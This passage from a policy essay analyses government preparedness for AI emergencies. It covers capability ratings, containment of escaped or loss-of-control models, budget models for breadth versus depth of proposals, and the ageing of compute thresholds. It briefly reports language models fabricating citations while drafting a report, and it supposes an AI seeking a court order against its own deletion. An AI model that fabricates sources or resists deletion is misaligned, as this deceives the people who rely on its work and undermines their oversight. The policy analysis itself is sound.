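| No-regret | Applicable, effectiveness of 2 or 3, side effects of 1 or 2 | Counts | Does not count |
| Decisive only | Effectiveness of 3, side effects of 1 or 2 | Counts | Does not count |
| Do no harm | Effectiveness of 2 or 3, side effects of 1 | Does not count | Does not count |
| No substitute | Necessary, effectiveness of 2 or 3 | Counts | Does not count |
| Worst case | Necessary, effectiveness of 2 or 3, severity of 3 | Counts | Does not count |

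No rule adds the scores together, so high effectiveness cannot make up for terrible side effects. A government that changes its mind about risk can apply a different rule to the same ratings. None of the rules uses the test of whether a government could improvise the capability, which is for identifying the capabilities it has to build in advance.

### What the pilot found

The team rated the capabilities themselves and ran out of time after 13 of the 65, each rated at most twice. They treat the results as tentative and present them as an illustration of the method.

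All but one of the 13 capabilities needed preparation. Governments could improvise more in biological and cyber crises, where existing institutions already do some of the work, than in the other two kinds. Two forms of coordination, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked at or near the top under most rules, except the one that counts only decisive capabilities. Mobilising institutions was decisive in 4% of scenarios, while cutting off AI systems already in use was decisive in 32%, the highest share of any capability.

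If the ranking holds up in a full study, a government could begin with coordination before deciding how much risk to accept. Mengesha and colleagues recommend two first steps that require few resources: naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis, and checking which relationships with AI companies and foreign regulators would work in an emergency. During the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19, governments built such networks after each crisis had started.

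But coordination may rank high partly because of how the team rated it. Almost every crisis requires institutions to mobilise, and mobilising rarely hurts anybody, so coordination does well under any rule that counts scenarios. Under the rating instructions, raters also assume that whatever a capability depends on is missing and that whatever it hands over to is in place. Coordination mostly comes before other actions, so it gets credit for leading to shutdowns and inspections that the government may be unable to carry out. Containment looks worse under the same instructions, because raters assume that the government has nobody to detect the problem.

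The ranking is also hard to use because some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once, each with no realistic substitute. If a government had a 90% chance of having each of the 12, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 28% chance of having them all. A government that built only the top three capabilities on the list might be no safer in these scenarios than one that built none. Partial preparation helps more in biological scenarios, which needed only a few indispensable capabilities. The true number for the loss-of-control scenarios could be lower than 12, because one or two raters decided what was indispensable and people in real emergencies often find substitutes that planners did not expect, or higher, because 52 capabilities are still unrated.

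A full study would cover 65 capabilities in 28 scenarios, or 1,820 pairs. Each pair needs several ratings, and many pairs would need several experts for the results to be reliable. The team tried using language models as raters but wants to check them against human judgement first. Even a complete set of ratings would not be enough for a government to decide how to divide its money, because the rules rank capabilities without considering cost. The ratings would also leave out which capabilities a particular government already has.

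### Knowing when and how to use a power

An official who can shut down a model must still decide when to do it, for how long, and what the developer has to change before restarting. The White House banned Mythos without settled standards and lifted the ban within weeks, which suggests what can happen when nobody has made these decisions in advance. The Treasury used its broad spending power more successfully in 2008, but its staff had been discussing the options since the spring. A power probably needs at least a short memo on how to use it, which takes little work compared with creating the power.

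Winter and Bullock can answer that better information will lead to better decisions. A government that has read companies' test results for two years will be quicker to recognise a dangerous model. But officials who agree on what a model can do may still disagree about how much danger justifies shutting it down. A reader of Bullock's (2026) article on the strategy called deciding when to use the option the harder problem.

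Mengesha and colleagues admit that their method does not set triggers, the conditions under which a prepared action starts. They call this "a deliberate non-goal, and a real limit", and hope that agreement on what to build first will make disagreement about thresholds less damaging. This may be true of coordination, which a government can build without offending many people. It is less likely to be true of the power to shut down AI systems, for which the decision rules gave conflicting results.

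Their own first recommendation also mixes capabilities with proposals, because a document that names the agency in charge of each kind of crisis is the beginning of a plan.

### Abuse of flexible powers

Governments may misuse emergency powers. Winter and Bullock therefore leave broader emergency powers off their list, although many AI disasters would require fast executive action. They cite the American government's dispute with Anthropic. In their view, the government appeared to be using powers intended for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish a company for its legal position in a contract negotiation. But in a real emergency, people might want officials to be able to exclude an AI company from military supply chains or force it to change a model.

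They rely on elected politicians to oversee the measures they do recommend, and they consider reporting rules and better hiring hard to abuse. They also suggest that governments use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic and agrees with all their recommendations, doubts that the measures are so harmless, because a determined government can often turn a power into something far more forceful than its drafters imagined. Bullock concedes that he cannot promise nobody will abuse the new powers.

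Winter and Bullock's defence relies partly on White House oversight, which restrains an overzealous agency but not a president who wants the agency to be overzealous. Another reader of Bullock's article pointed to a Supreme Court ruling from a week earlier that lets the president fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. An agency in that position will find it harder to keep independent experts.

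Leaving out emergency powers also has a drawback. In the pilot, containment, such as cutting off a model or its computing power, was the only kind of capability needed in existential scenarios but not in global catastrophes. A government that adopted every information and hiring measure on Winter and Bullock's list would be more likely to notice an escaped model, but it might have no legal means of stopping it. Legislators could fill this gap with a conditional rule of the kind they describe. The rule might let an official suspend a single company's service for 72 hours and require a judge's approval for any extension. Somebody would have to draft it in detail and persuade a legislature to pass it, so the most dangerous capabilities cannot replace proposals.

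### Whether the strategy mainly delays regulation

AI companies gain from a strategy that postpones strict rules, even if the government never builds the capacity that was supposed to come with the delay. Governments can easily postpone rules without building capacity, because postponing takes no effort while capacity requires money from Congress every year. CAISI's budget shows this. The British AI Security Institute receives about ten times as much, and Winter and Bullock think even that is far below what a rational government would spend.

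They oppose broad federal bans on state AI laws and want new duties for the leading companies, so they are not simply making the industry's case. They also argue that people who favour strict rules should support their measures, because reporting requirements have a realistic chance of becoming law soon and a ban on frontier AI does not. Bullock expects companies to benefit as well, since a prepared government would be less likely to respond to public alarm with clumsy rules. This is a good argument for passing the measures but a weaker one for stopping there, because a legislature that has just passed one AI law may consider the subject dealt with.

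Timing is a larger problem. If institutions take years to build, as Winter and Bullock assume, and the 2027 forecast from Lifland and colleagues is right, a government that started in 2026 would face the first decisions with half-built institutions and few rules. Winter and Bullock accept that some regulation may become necessary once transformative AI is imminent. Their strategy therefore requires a way to tell when that is and rules that are ready by then.

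### Decisions that need an answer

Some decisions after an intelligence explosion call for a judgement about what is right or fair, which inspection cannot provide. Suppose an AI system asks a court to stop its owner from deleting it. A well-prepared government could give the court access to experts on machine consciousness and evidence about how the system works. Someone would still have to decide how strong the evidence must be, what protection the system deserves and whether each copy has the same rights.

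Leaving a decision open can also rule out some options. Until the law addresses such systems, owners will probably treat them as property, and companies will build businesses that depend on this. These companies would then have reason to fight any later protection for the systems. The promise between the United States and China to respect each other's sovereignty has a similar problem, because it loses its appeal once one side knows it has won.

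The pilot included a power-concentration scenario called "Winning the AGI Race" in which none of the 13 rated capabilities was indispensable. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that either their list is missing something or the scenario is not a problem for emergency response. The second explanation probably also applies to sharing the income from automated work and dividing resources in space, where the parties need terms they can accept more than a faster response.

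Defenders of capabilities can reply that strong institutions will work out better answers later, with more evidence and help from AI. This is partly persuasive for the status of digital minds, since people may learn much more about consciousness, and an early answer could be badly wrong. A government could set up a tribunal that could grant temporary protection while legislators decide. That would be a useful capability, but the tribunal could not hear any cases until someone had written down which systems may apply and what the protection includes.

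## How much breadth and how much depth a fixed budget should buy

A government with strong capabilities still needs some written proposals, and someone has to decide how many to write and how far to develop each one. People who favour many rough proposals and people who favour a few detailed ones disagree partly about quantities that neither side has measured, such as how much a memo achieves compared with a finished plan. A small model with invented numbers makes it easier to see which quantities matter.

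### A budget of twelve units

Suppose a think tank has 12 units of money and staff time. A shallow proposal, such as a memo, takes 1 unit. If the scenario it was written for occurs, it secures 0.3 of the possible value, which is the difference in value between an ideal response and an unprepared one. A deep proposal takes 6 units and secures 0.9. Those 6 units include writing the memo, so deepening an existing one takes 5 more. The think tank has thought of 12 scenarios, at most one of which will occur, and their probabilities add up to 0.8. The other 0.2 is the probability of a future the staff didn't foresee, in which none of the proposals helps.

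If the 12 scenarios are equally likely and have a combined probability of 0.8, each has a probability of about 0.067. Twelve cheap proposals cover them all and secure 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 on average. Two deep proposals cover only two and secure 2 × 0.067 × 0.9 = 0.12, half as much.

The result changes if two scenarios are much more likely than the rest. Suppose these two have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and the other ten have 0.03 each. Twelve shallow proposals still secure 0.24, because the total probability is still 0.8. Two deep proposals, one for each of the likelier scenarios, now secure 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

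| Portfolio (invented numbers) | Equal odds | Two likely scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve cheap proposals | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| One deep and six cheap | 0.18 | 0.375 |
| Two deep proposals | 0.12 | 0.45 |

The think tank can use five units to deepen one memo or to write five new ones. Deepening a memo secures another 0.6 of the value in its scenario, which has probability *p*. Five new memos secure 0.3 each in scenarios that had no proposal, which have an average probability *q*. Deepening is better if 0.6*p* is greater than 5 × 0.3*q*, so the think tank should deepen a proposal when its scenario is more than 2.5 times as likely as the next uncovered ones are on average.

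A planner can use this without precise probabilities. Two deep proposals beat twelve cheap ones if their scenarios have a combined probability above about 0.27, a third of the total for all foreseen scenarios. Experts who disagree about whether a scenario has a 10% or a 30% chance might still agree that two of the twelve make up more than a third of the total. If that total were 0.4 instead of 0.8, with the odds between scenarios unchanged, every figure in the table would halve and the ranking would stay the same.

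The result is more sensitive to the value of a memo. If that value is below 0.15, deep proposals are the better choice even when all the scenarios are equally likely. If it is 0.5, a scenario has to be more than 6.25 times as likely as the next uncovered ones to justify deepening. The Treasury's 2008 memo was probably worth more than 0.15, since officials already understood their options when the crisis came. The list of candidate policies in the worst tier of Anthropic's framework is probably worth less, because officials would still have to do nearly all the work.

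The 0.9 for a deep proposal may be too high. The Swiss authorities had a nearly complete plan for Credit Suisse but chose a merger instead. If officials set aside a third of deep plans, a deep proposal secures 0.6 on average, and its scenario has to be five times as likely as the next uncovered ones.

### Proposals that help in other scenarios

The calculation so far assumes that a deep proposal achieves nothing outside its own scenario. Defenders of depth think much of the work carries over. Suppose the scenarios are equally likely, and each of the ten without its own proposal gets some share of a deep proposal's value. Two deep proposals then secure 0.12 plus 0.6 times that share, so they beat twelve memos once the share is over a fifth. At a fifth, each of those ten scenarios gets only 0.18 (a fifth of 0.9), which is less than a memo written for it would secure, but the deep proposals'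 larger gains in their own two scenarios make up the difference.

The evidence on whether proposals can meet this threshold is thin and mixed. Mengesha and colleagues write that capabilities designed for one scenario rarely generalise well, citing Britain's influenza planning before COVID-19. Sarma and colleagues write that plans for demanding scenarios often provide tools that work well in easier ones. Neither team measures how often plans carry over. Both could be right, because influenza was a different problem from COVID-19 rather than a harder version of it. A plan for an AI system copying itself onto servers in several countries would include most of what officials need if the system stays on one company's servers, but a plan for the simpler case would leave out the calls to foreign governments.

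This is a reason to deepen some proposals for hard scenarios rather than likely ones. Suppose a hard scenario has a probability of 0.05, and its plan keeps half its value in each of four easier scenarios that are equally likely. The plan secures 0.045 in its own scenario and 0.09 across the others, for a total of 0.135. A plan that is useful only in one scenario, with a probability of 0.10, secures 0.09. Sarma and colleagues similarly advise planners to concentrate on scenarios that are plausible, serious, difficult and neglected, and warn against planning mainly for futures that seem comfortable.

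### Keeping money in reserve

The think tank could also wait to see which scenario is coming before paying to develop a proposal in depth. Suppose it writes six cheap proposals and keeps the other six units in reserve. Deepening a proposal normally costs five units, and the sixth covers the extra cost of hurrying. If all scenarios are equally likely, there is a 0.4 probability that one of the six proposals fits the scenario that occurs. That proposal secures 0.9 if a warning comes early enough to deepen it, and 0.3 if it doesn't. This plan beats writing twelve cheap proposals if the chance of a timely warning is over 50%.

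The threshold depends on debatable details. If hurried work used no more of the budget than patient work, the think tank could fund a seventh memo, and a 36% chance of warning would be enough. If two scenarios stand out, as in the table, the rival portfolio is two deep proposals, and a reserve with six memos beats it only if timely warning is over 71% likely. The comparison also assumes that the warning comes too late for staff to write a deep proposal from scratch. If they could, they would have less reason to write memos in advance.

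For a warning to be timely, somebody must notice the right sign and enough time must remain to finish the work. If the chance of noticing is 80% and the chance of then having enough time is 60%, the chance of both is 48%, just below the threshold.

Fast AI progress lowers both chances. If technology advanced ten times as fast as usual, a development that would normally give a year's warning would give about five weeks, but officials would not negotiate ten times as fast. Observers can also fall behind. Sarma and colleagues note that the International AI Safety Report, an annual assessment published in January 2025, needed two updates that autumn because AI capabilities had advanced too quickly for a yearly cycle. Between 17 November and 11 December 2025, four leading developers released major new models. Several scenarios might also begin at once, and the reserve would cover only one.

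The loss matters less for proposals that people can finish quickly, like the Treasury's 2008 terms for buying bank shares, than for a treaty on inspecting data centres. A think tank that expects short warnings should therefore fund work that depends on slow negotiations in advance, and keep a reserve for quicker measures such as standard contracts and executive orders.

### Research on parallel projects

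Economists have studied a similar choice in research and development. Richard Nelson worked on it at RAND in the 1950s for the Air Force, which had to choose between uncertain designs for new weapons. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he recommended running several projects in parallel during the early, cheap stages and choosing between them later. This made the most sense when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, did not know which design was best, and could build prototypes for a small part of the total cost.

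In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, Scherer (2011) works through an example from Nelson's 1961 article. Each prototype of a new fighter aircraft costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Each has a 40% chance of proving to be a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish. A bad design takes $100 million and 50 months to finish. The Air Force builds one or more prototypes, then finishes one, choosing a good design if it has one.

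| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost if each month of delay costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months | $148 million |
| Two at once | $88 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

Building two prototypes is faster and cheaper than building one, because the second prototype raises the chance of avoiding an expensive design. If delay costs $1 million a month, three prototypes are best. Scherer objects that Nelson left out the strategy in the last row, in which the Air Force builds a second prototype only if the first disappoints. This strategy has the lowest development cost but takes longest, so it is best only if delay costs less than about $500,000 a month. In an intelligence explosion, delay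 would be harmful, which favours working on alternatives at the same time.

Nelson's result supports preparing several options for the same scenario, like the four in the Treasury's memo, more than it supports preparing for several scenarios. His prototypes were alternative ways to get one fighter, and building them revealed which was best. Similarly, a think tank might sketch three ways to license AI developers, show them to lawyers and congressional staff, and develop the one that holds up best under their review. Writing a treaty and a licensing law for different scenarios may reveal flaws in both, but it won't reveal whether the United States and China will be in a close race.

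When the choice between breadth and depth is hard and the stakes are high enough, a government may do best to spend more and develop several alternatives in depth. Scherer describes how American authorities supported five methods of producing material for an atomic bomb and took four into production. In May 1942, they expected each method to cost about $100 million. The ranking of the methods by how promising they seemed changed several times between 1940 and 1943, so a government that had backed only the early favourite might have chosen badly. Few organisations preparing AI policy have a budget that large.

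### The breadth–depth dilemma

Moreno-Bote, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues (2020), in *Heuristics and optimal solutions to the breadth–depth dilemma*, treat the choice between breadth and depth as a search problem. A searcher has a fixed number of trials to divide among many options, each with an unknown chance of success, and must assign all the trials before seeing any results. The searcher then picks the option that looks best. If many options get one trial each, several will look equally promising. Spending many trials on just two options gives good estimates of both, but they may both be mediocre.

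If every chance of success from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the best estimate for an option that succeeded *n* times in *L* trials is (*n* + 1)/(*L* + 2). With *M* options tested *L* times each, the expected success rate of the option finally chosen is:

1 − [1^*M* + 2^*M* + … + (*L* + 1)^*M*] / [(*L* + 1)^*M* × (*L* + 2)]

With four trials, testing four options once each gives 0.65 and testing two options twice each gives 0.61, so breadth is better. With 100 trials, testing ten options ten times each gives 0.87, while testing 100 options once each gives only 0.67, because about half of them succeed and the chooser has to pick among those at random.

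The best strategy changes abruptly as the number of trials grows. With up to about five trials, the chooser should spread them as widely as possible. With more than about seven, they should test only a number of options close to the square root of the number of trials. The change comes at about three trials if most options are good, and at about ten if most are bad, since good options are then harder to find. The best division of trials is usually slightly uneven, but the square-root rule comes close to it.

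People seem to follow this pattern fairly well without calculating. In *Balance between breadth and depth in human many-alternative decisions*, participants divided a search budget among dozens of imaginary apricot suppliers. *Fluctuations in Sequential Many-Alternative Decisions Reveal Strategies Beyond Immediate Reward Maximisation* reports that people adjust breadth and depth almost optimally as their budget and the quality of the options change. Policy planners get far less practice and may never learn whether a proposal they dropped would have worked.

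If the think tank applied the square-root rule directly, it would develop three or four proposals with a budget of 12. But the rule assumes that the chooser can pick whichever option looks best, and a think tank cannot pick which scenario occurs. It may have an excellent plan for a slow year and then face a fast one. Like Nelson's result, the rule is more useful for choosing between designs for one scenario. If most policy ideas are bad, a think tank should sample more of them before developing any.

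Moreno-Bote and colleagues also consider a chooser who assigns trials in waves and learns from each wave before the next. The best strategy then starts broad and narrows to the options that did well, as if a think tank wrote several memos and developed one further. However, dividing all the trials in advance by the square-root rule gives a result less than 9% worse. Scherer similarly found that the total number of research projects mattered more than their exact schedule. Both results concern learning which option is good. A warning about which scenario is coming can be worth more, since it can raise the value of the right proposal from 0.3 to 0.9.

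### Four levels of military plan

American military commanders also prepare for many crises that never happen, and they do not work every plan out in full. The Army War College's *Contingency Plans* describes four levels of detail:

| Level | Product | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Commander's estimate | Several possible courses of action, in a briefing or memo |
| 2 | Base plan | How the operation would run, the main forces, their support and the expected timing, normally without annexes |
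| 3 | Concept plan | A shortened operational plan, sometimes with a schedule for moving forces, which may need considerable expansion before use |
| 4 | Operations plan | A complete plan with every relevant annex, the specific forces and resources, and a schedule for moving them |

Commanders write some of these plans because classified guidance requires them, and others for dangers particular to their region. At the lower levels, they can cover a contingency without writing a full operations plan. A concept plan is also a form of staging, because planners need time to expand it.

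The budget model can include an intermediate level. Suppose a drafted text costs three units and secures 0.6. Turning a memo into a drafted text costs two units, which is worthwhile if the scenario is over twice as likely as the next uncovered ones. Turning the drafted text into a deep proposal costs three more units for the same gain, so the scenario has to be over three times as likely. A scenario 2.5 times as likely would therefore get only a drafted text. The think tank would have a few full plans, some drafted texts and many memos.

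The military's use of four levels does not prove that it divides its effort well. Commanders also have an advantage over a think tank, because the forces in a level 4 plan already take orders from the same government. A think tank that writes the schedule for a data-centre inspection can't assign the inspectors.

### When AI writes the drafts

AI has already reduced the labor needed for some policy writing. Language models wrote most of the text of the RAND report by Sarma and colleagues. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and later Claude Opus 4.5 drafted it from the lead researcher's outlines. Over dozens of rounds, people found problems, the models proposed revisions, and people checked the revisions. Sarma and colleagues believe this let a small team produce a more thorough report more quickly, though they do not quantify how much time or labor they saved.

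People still had a lot to do, because the models cited papers that did not exist, attributed quotations to the wrong people, confused separate concepts and overstated how confident their sources were. Each of the four coauthors independently checked every reference before publication. Drafting and revision lasted from October to December 2025, and peer review was still under way in February. Those language models are now about a year old, so similar work would probably need fewer corrections today. But a mistake in a law or a treaty would do more damage than one in that report, which summarised public writing about forecasts.

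Mengesha and colleagues used Claude to sort literature, draft and edit text, and write code for their study of government capabilities, but they did not yet trust their AI raters to replace human ones. In a larger study, they would ask experts to argue each case in words and might use a language model to convert the arguments into scores. In both projects AI sped up the writing, but human judgement remained the bottleneck.

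Suppose AI cuts the cost of a memo from 1 unit to 0.1, while deepening one still costs 5. Twelve memos now cost 1.2 units, and the think tank can also deepen two of them for 10. If all scenarios are equally likely, this portfolio secures 0.32, up from 0.24. If two scenarios are likelier than the rest, it secures 0.54, up from 0.45.

Cheaper drafts therefore move most of the budget into depth. After spending a tenth of its budget, the think tank has a memo for every scenario it can think of, and it can then only look for new scenarios or deepen the proposals it has. Five units now buy 50 memos, so by the earlier rule a scenario would have to be 25 times as likely as the next uncovered ones to justify deepening, but that rule applies only while some known scenarios still lack a memo.

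Drafts that use little of the budget also strengthen the case for keeping a reserve. The think tank could write all twelve memos and wait for a warning before deepening one. If all twelve scenarios are equally likely, this beats deepening two in advance when the chance of a timely warning is over 17%, down from 50% before. If two scenarios are more likely than the rest, the threshold falls only slightly, from 71% to 63%.

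These gains shrink if people have to check the drafts. If checking brings the cost of a usable memo back up to 0.5, twelve memos take half the budget and the think tank can deepen only one. With equal odds it secures 0.28, which halves the improvement. Drafts from the same language model may also share mistakes, which would make twelve memos a weaker portfolio than twelve with independent mistakes. Sarma and colleagues found no consistent bias in their drafts, but they watched for blind spots common to several models.

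AI will make some of the deepening cheaper as well. It can search for legal obstacles, compare a draft with existing statutes and write the scripts for exercises. If this cut the cost of deepening from 5 units to 3.2, the think tank could write all twelve memos at 0.1 each and deepen three of them, which would secure 0.36 with equal odds. The rest of the cost comes from work that AI can support but not replace:

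- Negotiation requires the consent of people whose interests conflict. AI can suggest a compromise within minutes, but a diplomat still needs permission from home to accept it, and may gain by waiting.
- Trust between an organisation and officials takes time to develop. A congressional aide who receives fifty competent drafts in a week will probably still read the one from somebody they know, so cheap writing may even make relationships more valuable.
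- Legal authority comes from legislatures, courts and agencies. Faster legal research would not have removed the doubts about US securities law in the Credit Suisse plan.

An organisation that used to spend most of its time writing should therefore move people into negotiation and legal work as drafting gets cheaper, but it should not expect that work to speed up at the same rate. If anything, these tasks limit how much depth money can buy. A donor can pay for ten more lobbyists, but the committee chair whose support they need will have no more time to meet them.

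### What the budget model leaves out

The model treats all scenarios as equally important. A planner can correct this by multiplying each scenario's probability by its stakes. A scenario with a 3% chance and ten times the usual stakes then counts as much as an ordinary one with a 30% chance, so it may deserve a deep proposal. But people disagree about the stakes at least as much as about the probabilities.

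The think tank in the model also works alone. In reality, a scenario is already partly covered if somebody else has written a good memo on it, and another memo adds little. If twenty organisations each applied the rule to the same probabilities, they could all deepen proposals for the same two scenarios. They would do better to share lists of their proposals and let some organisations specialise in unlikely scenarios.

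A ready plan can draw officials into the wrong response, a harm the model leaves out. Suppose that having two deep proposals loses 0.1 of the possible value whenever one of the other ten scenarios occurs. If all the scenarios are equally likely, the proposals' total value falls from 0.12 to about 0.05. If two scenarios are much more likely than the rest, it falls only from 0.45 to 0.42, so depth is still the better choice. A proposal can also change the probabilities. For example, a credible treaty text might make a coordinated halt more likely, which would make the text more valuable than the model estimates.

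The model also leaves out the delay between writing a proposal and using it. A deep proposal secures 0.9 whether its scenario arrives next month or in three years, even though the technology, officials and companies it names may all have changed by the later date.

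## How prepared proposals lose relevance, and how fast

The scenario that a proposal is written for today may be years away. A proposal loses relevance when it stops fitting the technology, the actors or the problem its drafters had in mind. Some changes make only one clause obsolete, while others make the whole text useless. Drafters could have foreseen some of these changes.

### A cutoff stops tracking the danger

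Many AI laws apply only to the most powerful models. Because danger is hard to measure directly, drafters identify those models by something easier to measure, such as the cost of training. SB 1047, a safety bill that California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, combined two such measures. It covered a model if training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at market prices, according to the archived text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024).

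In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, one of the best reasoning models of its time. Winter and Bullock note that DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model R1 was built on. That figure leaves out research and failed experiments, but so did SB 1047's $100 million cutoff, which counted only the cost of the computing used for training. They conclude that the cutoff would have been more or less obsolete within months. This is right if the aim was to cover every highly capable model. But the largest American training runs would almost certainly still have exceeded the bill's thresholds, so it would have kept covering the companies it mainly concerned.

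The cutoff would also have been hard to fix. From 2027 a state agency could have reset the computing threshold, but without a new bill the $100 million threshold would have changed only with inflation. Since a model had to meet both thresholds to be covered, lowering the computing threshold could not have extended the bill to models that cost less than $100 million to train. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more of it, so the bill would have exempted larger and larger training runs.

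The drafters knew about this problem. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an earlier version of the bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and models that could be expected to perform similarly. That wording could have covered an efficient model however little its training cost. *SB 1047 is weakened*, a commentary on the amendments, describes how the cost test replaced it. Winter and Bullock think the change was probably meant to reassure startups. If so, the drafters gave up a more durable definition to gain political support for a bill that Newsom then vetoed.

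### Compute thresholds in late 2026

Most current rules set a threshold for computing power but not for cost. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations in the European Union and 10²⁶ in California and New York (Rijo 2026, *Explaining frontier model*).

A law that applies to models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power can end up covering too many models or too few. Developers use more computing power each year, so models that are ordinary for their time come to exceed the threshold. As training methods improve, dangerous models can also fall below it. The threshold therefore has to rise if the law is meant to cover only the few most advanced models, and fall if it is meant to cover every model above a certain level of danger.

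European governments have mostly complained that the threshold is too low. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies. The European Commission can change the figure without new legislation. But *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to doing so, although the figure dated from 2023 and observers expected tens of models to pass it within months. The power to update a rule therefore does not guarantee that anyone will use it. One reason to hesitate is that companies want to know in advance which rules will apply to them.

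Americans are having a similar argument. In late November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised a proposed safety cutoff of 10²⁵ FLOPs. He said it was about a hundredth of the computing power associated with leading models and could burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. His objection is strong if the law is meant for the leading laboratories, but weaker if a model the size of last year's leaders can now do more damage than they could.

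California made its next law harder to update. SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, uses the 10²⁶ threshold and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenues above $500 million, according to the National Law Review. An earlier draft let the Attorney General adjust which developers the law covered. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee reports that amendments replaced this power with yearly recommendations to the legislature. The first are due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Legislators would have to pass a bill to act on them. DeepSeek had released R1 months before Newsom signed the law, so legislators had a recent example of how fixed definitions could become outdated.

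*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, favours laws like SB 53 because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules. Such laws mainly require companies to publish their safety policies and report incidents, and these requirements should age better than a list of required safeguards. But a transparency law still has to define which companies it covers, and that definition can go out of date.

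### New technology replaces the old

The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Winter and Bullock use as a warning against early rules, failed more completely. Record companies feared that digital tape recorders would let people make perfect copies of music. Congress required manufacturers to block copies of copies and to pay royalties on recorders and blank media. It also protected consumers from lawsuits over copying at home. People soon copied music with personal computers instead.

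The copying controls, the royalties and most of the consumer protections depended on the same definition of a recorder. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the definition excluded even a portable MP3 player, because the player copied its files from a computer. Congress had deliberately left out general-purpose computers. Its members could have foreseen that computers might one day be used to record music, but they could hardly have foreseen that millions of people would swap compressed music files over the internet.

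The EU's AI Act has a milder version of this problem. It regulates models rather than the companies that make them, and the regulator cannot change this because it is written into the statute. Winter and Bullock note that it is often unclear whether modifying a model creates a new one, with all the duties that follow. The law still works, but this part would fit badly if developers stopped releasing separate models and let a single system keep learning.

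### A new government withdraws the rule

A proposal can also fail even when its technical content still applies. President Biden signed an executive order in October 2023, under which the Commerce Department proposed that developers of the most advanced models report their safety test results and how they protected their model weights. The companies did not object to the basic idea, though OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes to what they would report and how often. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it, and the government abandoned the proposed rule.

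Only the legal basis had failed, but the rest of the rule depended on it. The drafters could easily have foreseen this, since a new president can cancel an executive order on the first day and an election was due in November 2024. Some conservatives also objected to the rule's reliance on the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. A law would have been safer, but Congress was passing very few. The rule may still have been a reasonable gamble.

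The government still needed the information after the administration abandoned the rule. In June 2026, the same administration set up a voluntary process for developers to share models before release. If the government had been collecting reports since 2024, it would probably have known better what to ask for.

### The company changes form

In 2020, researchers led by Cullen O'Keefe at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a windfall clause, in which an AI developer would promise to give away part of its profits if they ever exceeded some extraordinarily high level, such as 1% of the world's economic output. A company might agree early because the promise costs little while such profits look unlikely.

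OpenAI already had a similar arrangement. A nonprofit controlled the company, and investors could earn at most a fixed multiple of their money (100 times for the earliest investors). Anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose. The change removed the limits on investors' returns and left the nonprofit with about a quarter of the shares.

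The windfall clause is still usable, because it suits any company and a threshold set as a share of world output keeps up with economic growth. The restructuring changed who needed to sign it. In 2020 a planner could have put OpenAI near the bottom of the list of companies to sign up, because its own rules already sent the largest profits to a nonprofit. The clause would now make much more difference at OpenAI but be harder to obtain, since shareholders with no limit on their returns would pay for it. The researchers could not have predicted this restructuring, but they could have known that a young company might reorganise to raise money.

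### Old scenarios stay in use

A portfolio of sound proposals can still lose relevance if the list of scenarios behind it is old. The US government's 15 National Planning Scenarios were mostly about terrorism, and it kept using them after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005. Its list of target capabilities published in 2007 still drew on the same 15. Federal planners moved to a broader assessment of national risks in 2011.

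The scenarios included a major hurricane, but the overall mix reflected the fears of the early 2000s and gave natural disasters too little weight. Hurricanes were a known danger, so the planners could have given natural disasters more weight from the start, and after Katrina they had an obvious reason to do so.

AI scenarios may need renewing much sooner. Mengesha and colleagues compared their library with the UK government's five scenarios for 2030. Each crisis in the library could happen in at least two of the five, but most fit the fast "Take-Off" scenario better than "Slow Burn". If progress slowed, much of a library written in August 2026 would become less useful. Britain's main assessment of security risks would instead become less useful if progress sped up, because it leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. If technology advanced at ten times its usual pace, two years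 would bring as much change as twenty do now.

### A measured rate from medicine

Nobody appears to have measured how quickly policy proposals go out of date, but medical researchers have measured this for systematic reviews, which summarise the findings of studies on a treatment. As with policy proposals, people prepare these reviews for later decisions, and new research can overturn them.

*How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (Shojania, Sampson and colleagues, 2007) followed 100 reviews published between 1995 and 2005. Each used controlled trials to assess a drug, device or procedure. The researchers counted a review as needing an update if new trials changed the statistical significance of a main result or changed the size of the effect by at least half. They also counted important changes that might not show up in these figures, such as evidence of a new harm.

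The median review lasted 5.5 years before it needed an update (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 7.6 years). But 23% needed one within two years of publication and 15% within one, and 7% were already out of date when published. Only 11% needed an update within two years of the end of the search for studies. Part of a review's useful life therefore passes while people write, check and publish it. A policy proposal that spends a year in consultation loses part of its useful life in the same way.

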